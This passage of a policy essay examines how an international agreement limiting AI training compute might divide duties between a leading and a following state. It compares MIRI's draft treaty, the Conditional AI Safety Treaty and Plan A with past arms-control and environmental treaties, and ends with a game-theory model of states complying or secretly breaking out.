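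Other measures of equality give stranger results. If each state gave up 3 units, the leader would have 7 and the follower 1. The follower might also have four times the leader's population, roughly as China does compared with the United States. Sharing 8 units equally per person would then give the follower 6.4 and the leader 1.6.

Present holdings can also mislead when the two states are growing at different speeds. Suppose that without an agreement the leader would have 15 units in two years and the follower 10. A freeze would leave the leader with 5 fewer units than that, a reduction of a third, and the follower with 6 fewer, a reduction of 60%. The freeze therefore has more depth for the follower, even though the table shows no cut for either state. Self-set targets may have no depth, since a state can pick a limit it never expected to exceed.

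The real gap is probably wider than in the example. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Plan A, a proposal for a US-China deal discussed below, assumes that before the deal the United States has 80% of the world's computing power, China 8% and everyone else 12%, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under those assumptions, a common ceiling at China's level would cut American computing power by 90%.

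### The case for equal duties

Equal duties look fair, which has practical value because a government can defend "the same rule for both" to its own parliament in one sentence. They also seem easy to check and appear to give no state a grievance. But several different rules could be called "the same rule for both", and each state will favour the one that burdens it least. The parties therefore have to agree first on how to measure equality, and most of their disagreement is about that measure.

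The best reply is to limit the dangerous activity itself. If training a model above a certain size is dangerous, it is dangerous in any country, which is a reason for a common limit regardless of who is ahead. Such a limit also doesn't take away anyone's chips. A leader with 2.5 times the follower's computing power could still train 2.5 times as many models of the permitted size, or serve more customers.

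How easy a duty is to check depends little on whether it is equal. To enforce a ceiling, inspectors only need to know whether a state is above it. To enforce an equal percentage cut, they also need to know what each state held at the start, which both states gain by overstating. Unequal fixed limits, such as 5 units for one state and 3 for the other, are therefore easier to check than an equal percentage cut.

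Under a common rule, no state can complain of formal second-class status, but the leader may still resent having given up 6 units when its rival gave up none.

### The case for unequal duties

Defenders of unequal duties can argue that states differ in capability, in capacity to carry out a duty, and in responsibility for the problem, and that some states won't join on equal terms.

A common limit on training already takes account of differences in capability, because it restrains only states with enough chips to exceed it. Exempting the weaker states would be risky. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch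 up within a couple of years.

Differences in capacity are a better argument for at least some unequal duties. A state without trained inspectors can't set up a competent testing agency in six months. That justifies giving it money, training and a later deadline for the agency, but not letting labs on its territory train larger models in the meantime, since banning a very large training run requires much less expertise than evaluating one.

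Responsibility for past development is a weaker reason for unequal duties in AI than responsibility for past emissions is in climate policy, because those emissions remain in the atmosphere and keep causing harm. Most of the danger these proposals address comes from models nobody has trained yet. But past development gave some countries a lead and large revenues, which is a fair reason to ask them to pay a larger share of inspection costs.

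The claim that some states will join only if they get looser limits is the hardest to test, because a state that would accept equal terms still gains by threatening to refuse them. When the threat is genuine, the other states can offer payments, access to models or a vote before they offer a looser limit. A looser limit is hard to take back, because a state that gets one for being behind will want to keep it after catching up. The agreement should therefore define when the concession ends.

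For a drafter, I would not treat this as one choice for the whole agreement; -- 

the limit on training can be the same for everyone while deadlines, payments and votes differ.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft of November 2025 sets limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The limits apply to every party, including the United States and China:

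- **Below 10^22 FLOP**, anyone may train a model without approval.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP**, the state must report the run in advance and open its code and data to inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the lab may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10^24 FLOP**, training is illegal, though the treaty's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
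- **Further training of models that predate the treaty** is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

Each party would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. A cluster of 16 takes about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and would take roughly two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden cluster below the limit is of little use for a banned run.

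The inequality is in who governs. An Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, appoints the head of the technical body, approves surprise inspections and sets the budget. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Other parties may join the debate if the Council invites them. A French lab that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector, while France would have no vote on the rules. American labs would need a Chinese signature too, but the United States could block any change it disliked.

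Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that the two countries matter most and that rules are easier to change when fewer governments must agree. The Council could admit more members later, and its members alone would pay the regular budget. Because both countries hold vetoes, the Council could still deadlock. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold without the Council's approval, but only for 30 days. The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what once took 9 × 10^24. The draft would also restrict research to try to prevent this.

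Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead". This may slightly overstate the loss, since American companies would keep their existing models and most of their chips, though they would be unable to extend the lead. China would be safe from an American breakthrough, but its labs would have to stop as well, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the permitted training compute. Middle powers would gain protection from both countries and access to permitted AI infrastructure, in return for a promise they would have little say in changing.

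### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that allows large training runs to continue under supervision. When development passes a threshold of training compute, auditors must examine the model and the developer's information security and management. If they find the risks unacceptable, an international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) can pause development.

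"Conditional" here refers to the size and danger of the model. It does not mean that one state's promise lapses when a rival breaks the same promise.

The duties are equal in form, but the compute threshold determines which states they affect in practice. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in earlier proposals for international agreements. A high threshold affects only states with frontier labs, while a low one also affects many states that have never trained a frontier model. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a shared international laboratory may train models. This treats states equally because none may train above that threshold on its own, but they would have to decide who runs the laboratory.

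The second trigger depends on judgment, and the tests behind it are weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said evaluations can't certify a system as safe. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A leading state's labs can usually continue if the institutes must prove danger, but if developers must prove safety, the most advanced labs stop first because their models are the least understood.

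Middle powers would have more influence in this network than in MIRI's Council. The review lists institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. Beijing would have good reason to reject a network that could stop Chinese labs but had no Chinese member.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, according to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Each country moves its chips into data centres that the other can inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a project contributor, both governments cap model capabilities at the same level and raise the cap at the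 same rate.

This is an equal duty on capability, but it favours the follower, which can keep advancing to the ceiling while the leader waits there. Companies must also publish their new algorithms. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that an "enforced tie" would suit China and treats this as a reason to expect China to agree.

The plan changes shares of computing power even more. Forethought reports that by 2040 the United States would have 35%, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. The American advantage over China would fall from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. But total computing power would grow about 10,000-fold over the 2030s, so American holdings would still rise more than 4,000-fold and China's about 25,000-fold. The United States would lose from the plan if it cares more about its lead over China than about its own holdings. A government worried about war or domination would care mostly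 about the lead.

Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to the plan, thinks that China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. The plan partly protects the American lead. Each country can destroy the other's data centres after a breach, but keeps reserve chips in proportion to its holdings before the deal. If both did so, the American advantage in computing power would return to 10 to 1, but China would keep the algorithms it had learned.

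Even this mutual threat could be unequal in practice. In the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author suggests that if the American economy relied more heavily on AI chips, China might gain from a round of destruction that hurt both countries.

The essay's main complaint is that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on a model that learns while in use. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. Under the plan, such bans are expected to follow the view of most nations "weighted by bargaining clout". A Plan A author replied that the project would welcome a better procedure, and that bargaining with full information still improves on the present. That may be true, but a state deciding whether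 to join would want to know how often it could lose. MIRI's vetoes are cruder, but they at least let two countries know this.

Other countries get less than the plan's language might suggest. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project recommends a deal "between all major world powers", but *Introducing Plan A* describes the others as observers without a real vote. They would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. By the plan's own figures, they would hold nearly half the world's computing power by 2040, and it is hard to believe they would remain content as observers.

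### What each side regards as fair

American writers disagree about whether the United States should accept anything close to parity. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 argues that tighter controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Forethought would like versions of Plan A that better preserve the present balance. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that Washington is most likely to reject the terms China would find most attractive, and that Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

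Friedman's account of Beijing is an outsider's guess. Chinese officials have called for fairness and reciprocity in relations with the United States, but either a common ceiling or a fixed ratio could fit those words. China may also see less need for a deal than Plan A assumes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points to China's strength in electricity, robots and manufacturing. The Plan A author replied that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so Washington's interest would grow if China caught up. By the same reasoning, each country would most want equal limits when its rival was least willing to agree to them.

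The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is the closest thing to a counter-proposal from the middle powers, since the group behind it, the Existential Risk Observatory, is Dutch. It gives national institutes a share in the decision to pause, which neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A does. Middle powers also have bargaining power. If Scher and colleagues are right that a halt by the two leading countries alone would last only a couple of years, those two countries need the others to comply and may have to give them votes in return.

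## Testing the choice against arms-control and environmental treaties

Governments have already tried most of these ways of dividing duties in treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and pollution. The Washington Naval Treaty gave each navy a fixed share. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has two classes of state, and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money. The Kyoto Protocol limited only richer countries, while the Paris Agreement lets every country choose its own target. The results range from very good to poor, but the treaties also differed in many other ways, so it takes some work to find out how much the division of duties mattered.

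### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, or 60% of the American allowance, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Separate ceilings for aircraft carriers gave Japan the same 60%. Other limits were the same for all five, such as a maximum of 35,000 tons for any new capital ship.

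Japan's naval planners doubted that 60% would be enough to win a war against the United States, and many of its admirals wanted 70%. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. The freeze applied to the United States, Britain and Japan, but it hurt the United States most. An American fleet crossing the Pacific without bases on the way would arrive weaker, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan's senior delegate also thought that his country would lose a shipbuilding race against the United States, whose economy was much larger. The 60% ceiling may well have been better for Japan than no treaty.

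The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty carried out its main cuts. The United States had to give up 30 capital ships, built or planned, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Their navies had to disable condemned ships within six months and destroy them within 18. Italy cheated on a smaller matter by building cruisers above the limit of 10,000 tons per ship, and France later exceeded its allowance by starting battleships in 1935 and 1936. Navies also spent more on cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each one but not how many a state could have.

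Another treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the ratios to cruisers and smaller ships. Japan was allowed almost 70% as much tonnage as the United States in these classes overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers, which its admirals cared about most. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced the deal through. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and he later died of the wound. Opponents of the treaties then drove their supporters out of the navy's leading posts.

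By November 1934, according to *No Ratios*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, Japan's ambassador in Washington had called the ratio system inappropriate and proposed one upper limit for all navies. Japan gave notice a month later. In the *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year. Japan's exit was lawful, so a count of breaches would not include the event that ended the agreement.

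Japan's demand for parity is good evidence that it resented the ratio, but other evidence suggests this was only part of why it left the treaty. France's allowance was only a third of the American one, yet France did not leave first. After Japan gave notice, the Northern Advocate's *Full Security* (1934) reported the French view that France would never have ended the treaty itself, but "so much the better" that someone else had. Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. The U.S. Naval Institute's history adds that governments had come to treat navies as a measure of status, and that spending on warships had begun to look like a cure for the Depression. Britain and the United States refused equal limits, so by 1935 there was probably no ratio that all three would have signed.

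### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, permits five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

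The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and India has long called the treaty discriminatory. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed it, and announced it again in 2003. It is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause, and many parties do not accept that its withdrawal was valid (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

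States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have a very good compliance record. The IAEA's board has found six of them (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), about 3% of the total, in breach of their inspection agreements. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb. Some of the other states would never have wanted one, and many rely on an American promise to defend them, so not all of this restraint is due to the treaty.

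Whether the five nuclear-weapon states comply depends on how one reads Article VI. If it only requires sincere negotiation, a state can comply for decades while keeping its weapons. The International Court of Justice read it more strictly in its 1996 advisory opinion, cited by InDepthNews (2026), and said the negotiations must actually lead to disarmament. Neither reading sets a deadline. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, nine-tenths of them American and Russian, according to estimates in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the decline came from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* argues that none of the five can credibly claim to comply today.

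#### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They failed in 2015 and 2022, and again on 22 May 2026 after four weeks in New York. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft forward because he saw that there was no consensus.

*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the previous two conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed conference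 on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) instead attributes the latest failure to differing views on disarmament.

Goodman's explanation fits the last days of the talks better. By then, the five nuclear-weapon states had won most of the argument about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific steps from the draft that would have bound them. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A reference to maintaining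 human control over nuclear weapons was also removed. Many other states disliked the result, but they did not prevent agreement.

The five nuclear-weapon states also disagreed about who should disarm first. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) contrasts this with 2022, when Russia alone blocked agreement. The American delegation said all five had duties under Article VI and proposed talks among them. China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks. A country that is behind in AI could use the same argument against equal limits on computing power.

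The treaty and its duties remain in force. In November 2026, Khotcholava found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Their next review is in 2031.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments first agreed to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention of 1985, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts in the chemicals damaging it. Two years later the Montreal Protocol limited those chemicals, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. Richer countries at first had to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out by 1996.

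Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year had the same final duty but a later deadline. For CFCs, the deadline was 2010, with interim limits from 1999. Since 1991 a Multilateral Fund, paid for by richer countries, has covered the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It has approved more than $4 billion of spending, which is cheap for a treaty of this scope. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

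The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they later restricted imports of some products containing the chemicals. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose suppliers and customers as more states joined.

Finke counts 198 parties to the Vienna Convention, and the Montreal Protocol has the same number. None has left, and together they have ended about 99% of their use of the controlled chemicals. In one early failure, Russia and several other former Soviet states could not meet the stricter 1996 deadline. Russia closed its CFC factories only in 2000, with money from foreign donors. The illegal Chinese production of CFC-11 described above came later.

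The grace period also had drawbacks. Developing countries' use of CFCs rose at first, and smugglers sold cheap CFCs in countries that had already banned new production.

### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for richer countries and the former communist states of Europe, averaged over 2008 to 2012. The European Union promised to cut emissions by 8% from 1990 levels, the United States by 7%, and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had to report their emissions but had no limits, and the protocol set no date or income level at which they would get one.

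In July 1997, before negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol were over, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that limited richer countries' emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

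Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2010 they were more than 15% above it. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would leave, saying that compliance would cost about C$14 billion and that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, before anyone could hold Canada to its target.

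All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, examined the final figures for the 36 countries that took part fully. They found that 27 kept their own emissions within their limits, while the other nine emitted too much and complied by using credits from abroad. The group as a whole beat its target by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

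Most of that surplus had nothing to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes of it to "hot air", allowances that former communist countries did not need because their industries had collapsed after 1990. In the terms used earlier, the depth of Russia's duty was below zero, because the protocol allowed it to emit far more than it would have emitted anyway.

The two main ways a country could get credits were to buy another country's unused allowances or to pay for a project that cut emissions elsewhere, often in a developing country. Japan's average emissions were 1.4% above the base year, but it subtracted 3.9 percentage points for carbon taken up by forests and 5.9 for purchased credits, and so reported a cut of 8.4%. Buying a real cut abroad does as much for the climate as making one at home, but some of the cuts were not real. Anja Kollmuss and colleagues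 at the Stockholm Environment Institute concluded in 2015 that about three-quarters of the credits from one scheme, Joint Implementation, may not have represented any extra reduction.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its emissions target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would lose 130 million tonnes of its next allowance, and could not sell allowances in the meantime. But each country also negotiated its next allowance, so it could ask for 130 million tonnes more or refuse a second target, as Japan and Russia did. The amendment that set targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020, entered into force on the last day of that period.

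### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives every party the same procedural duties. Each must submit a target, known as a nationally determined contribution, replace it every five years with a more ambitious one, and report on progress. The parties choose the targets themselves and have no legal duty to achieve them. Richer countries must also provide money, however, and poorer ones get more flexibility in reporting. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on richer countries leading with economy-wide emissions cuts, because a binding duty might have needed the Senate's approval.

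Finke counts 194 parties to the Paris Agreement. Only the United States has left. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026.

Compliance with the procedure has been patchy. New targets were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties (29%) had submitted one by September, according to Finke. The number passed a hundred around the climate conference that November. Richer countries had also promised $100 billion a year by 2020 but did not reach that sum until 2022, by the count of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

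The targets are also too weak to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if every country met its target. Countries can therefore comply fully with the agreement's procedures and still collectively miss its temperature goal.

### What explains the different results

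The Montreal and Kyoto protocols both gave poorer countries lighter duties, yet Montreal nearly eliminated the chemicals it covered, while Kyoto lost the largest rich emitter. Lighter duties are therefore not enough on their own to make a treaty fail. They may still have contributed to Kyoto's problems, because Montreal had several advantages that Kyoto lacked, and two treaties are too few to separate the effects. Comparisons within each treaty are more informative.

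Cheap substitutes mattered. American companies had already replaced CFCs in most spray cans, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes for their other uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run and bring more than a trillion dollars in benefits, even if no other country joined. A state that expects to gain that much has little need for the agreement to be fair. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the protocol also covers, is a useful comparison because the parties were the same but farmers found it harder to replace. Richer countries were due to give it up by 2005, but that year the United States got exemptions for more than a third of its original use.

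Side payments also mattered, at least in getting countries to join. India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer countries agreed to the fund. The donors set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if the two countries joined, and both did. The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to isolate. They probably helped persuade South Korea, which exported goods made with CFCs, but other countries joined when the fund, the substitutes and the trade rules all gave them reasons to do so.

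Falling output and shallow targets explain much of Kyoto's perfect compliance record, but they don't show that the protocol had no effect. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that the protocol's limits reduced domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries that accepted them. These countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, did not change, because emissions from imports made up the difference. This is a drawback of the unequal duties themselves, since production could move to countries that had no limits.

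The Byrd-Hagel resolution is the best evidence that unequal duties kept a state out of a treaty, because the Senate unanimously stated that objection in advance. But the senators also objected to the economic cost, and a treaty with equal duties that was strong enough to matter would have cost the United States at least as much. The later American exits from the Paris Agreement, under which every country follows the same procedure and sets its own target, suggest that equal treatment would not have been enough to keep the United States in. Canada's complaint about China is similarly weak evidence, since a government facing a bill of C$14 billion has a strong reason to talk about fairness instead of cost.

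Across the five cases, unequal duties seem to affect who joins and who stays more than whether members comply. Japan and India objected to having less than others, while the United States and Canada objected to having to do more. All four gave reasons that served their interests, so one shouldn't take them at face value. Still, a drafter who looked only at members' compliance would miss most of the damage, because a state that leaves or never joins isn't counted. Shishlov and colleagues' 36 compliant countries, for example, include neither the United States nor Canada.

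### Inequality that ends and inequality that lasts

The Montreal Protocol set exact dates for ending developing countries' lighter duties and funded the change. The Kyoto Protocol's main bargain did neither. China became the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 without becoming subject to a limit, and fairly rich countries such as Singapore and Qatar never had one. American politicians could cite these exemptions as an argument against the treaty.

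Inequality between members need not be temporary for a treaty to last. The NPT has kept its two classes of member for more than half a century and lost only one state. This is partly because a state without nuclear weapons benefits when its neighbours have none either, whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do. The treaty also partly compensates states without nuclear weapons by helping them with civilian nuclear power. The IAEA, which carries out the treaty's inspections, is tiered too. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

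The NPT's inequality does harm mainly by making other states unwilling to accept further obligations. Brazil and Egypt have declined the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, partly because the five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. The other states also gave up some of their bargaining power in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for political promises about disarmament. The five have been able to weaken those promises at later conferences. If the other states had renewed the treaty for ten years at a time, the five would have had to show some progress at each renewal, though at the risk of losing the treaty altogether.

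The Washington Naval Treaty falls between these cases. Japan received something valuable in return for its lower ratio, and the treaty had an early end date, but it had no provision for raising Japan's share if Japan grew stronger. When the parties met to renegotiate, they argued over rank as well as tonnage.

An AI agreement could tie the end of a concession to something an inspector can measure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the leader holds 10 units of computing power and the follower 4, and that the follower gets a looser reporting rule. The looser rule could lapse after three years or when the follower reaches 8 units, whichever comes first. A similar clause tied to emissions or income might have made Kyoto easier to defend in Washington, though China and India might then have refused to sign. The Montreal case doesn't prove that the expiry date was decisive, because the fund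 and the substitutes also made the deadline easier to accept.

### How far AI resembles these cases

A limit on computing power looks most like the Washington treaty. Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and few, and outsiders can count them. Finke adds that the treaty put numerical limits on technology nobody had yet built. The treaty also shows how states might get round such a limit. Navies that could not build more battleships built better cruisers, and labs that could not use more computing power would work on better algorithms and data, so Finke expects AI to keep improving under a cap. But a battleship took years to build and had only one purpose, while a data centre can go up in months and switch from serving customers to training a model without any outward change.

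The resemblance to the NPT depends on the proposal. An agreement that let existing leaders keep models forbidden to everyone else would reproduce the NPT's two classes of states and the dispute over when the leaders must give them up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft avoids this division for training but reserves control for the United States and China. Wasil and colleagues' account of the IAEA suggests a milder inequality, in which advanced states have guaranteed seats but no vetoes. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage over AI inspectors, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, while thieves can copy a finished model.

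The Montreal Protocol is the most attractive precedent and probably the most misleading one. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers, so refusing to sell them to non-parties could work at least as well as it did for CFCs. Access to safe models or payments for inspectors would be an obvious counterpart to the protocol's fund. However, AI has no cheap substitute. A company could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators, but a lab that gives up its most capable model loses what its customers and government want.

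Timing is the other large difference. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the limit on dangerous training runs took effect for the follower after a Montreal-style delay of ten years, or even one year, the follower could overtake the leader before it had to comply. Ozone loss builds up slowly from the emissions of many countries, so a country that started late did limited harm, while a single dangerous AI system might do most of its damage at once.

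AI negotiators should expect two problems that Kyoto faced, opposition in the Senate and the movement of production abroad. An agreement that limited American labs but not Chinese ones would have almost no chance of approval in Washington, and computing work can move abroad more easily than a steel mill. Kyoto also let countries trade emissions credits, which makes sense for carbon because a tonne does the same harm wherever it enters the air, so a cut in one place can make up for excess in another. An AI agreement should not let parties trade safety-testing duties in this way, because one lab's extra tests do not make another lab's untested model any safer.

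The Paris Agreement is the treaty most like the promises that labs have already made. Under the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company publishes its own safety framework and decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Like a national climate target, such a framework is easy to adopt and easy to loosen, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. Paris also has common reporting rules and a date for the next target, and both would improve the AI companies' promises. But most parties to Paris missed a deadline by more than six months. Climate change develops over decades, whereas in AI a delay of that length is about as long as the leader's entire lead.

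| Treaty | How duties differed | Who joined | How far parties complied | Who stayed out or left | What else explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Fixed shares: Japan 60% of the American allowance, France and Italy 33% | Five naval powers | High on scrapping capital ships; some cheating on cruisers and later on battleships | Japan, by lawful notice in 1934 | Freeze on Pacific bases; Japanese politics; changed views of military spending |
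| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons; the others may not acquire them | 191 parties | High for the others, with six found in breach of inspection agreements; disputed for the five | India, Pakistan and Israel never joined; North Korea left | American defence promises; help with civilian nuclear power |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Same final duty, with CFC deadlines of 1996 and 2010 | 198 parties | About 99% of controlled chemicals ended; Russia late | Nobody left | Cheap substitutes; a fund of over $4 billion; trade restrictions |
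| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Emission limits for richer and former communist countries only | 36 countries took part fully in the first round of limits | All 36 complied, nine of them by using credits | The United States never ratified; Canada left | Collapse of Soviet-era industry; purchased credits; a weak penalty |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Common procedure, self-set targets | 194 parties | 57 new targets submitted by September 2025, seven months after the deadline | The United States left twice | Shallow targets; no duty to achieve them |

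## Calculating whether each state would comply or cheat

The treaties on warships, nuclear weapons and pollution were weakened more by states that left or never joined than by members that cheated. An agreement to pause AI development could fail either way, since a country that accepts the terms may still train models in secret. Gan analyses both decisions in a single game between a leader and a follower, so a drafter can see how a country's position affects both its willingness to join and its temptation to cheat.

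In this game, both countries stop work on more capable models but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. Either may attempt a breakout, a secret advance meant to gain a lead before the other can respond. The response window is the time the other country has to discover the breakout and restart its own programme before it is too late.

### The four payoffs

A country's payoff depends on its own choice and its rival's. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. A catastrophe destroys both. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

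| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of control | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it breaks out and the rival doesn't answer | 20% | All | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| C: both countries pause | 10% | Half | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| R: both countries race | 40% | Half | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S: it waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

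This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman dispute that order of payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that a state would rather pause as long as its rival pauses too, which they call a trust dilemma. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous a lone breakout would be. If its chance of catastrophe were above 34% instead of 20%, Gan's formula would put T below C, and a country that trusted its rival to pause would have no reason to cheat. A drafter can't know which figure a foreign government believes. It seems safer to assume that cheating is tempting, because monitoring that deters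 a tempted government will also deter one that is less tempted.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

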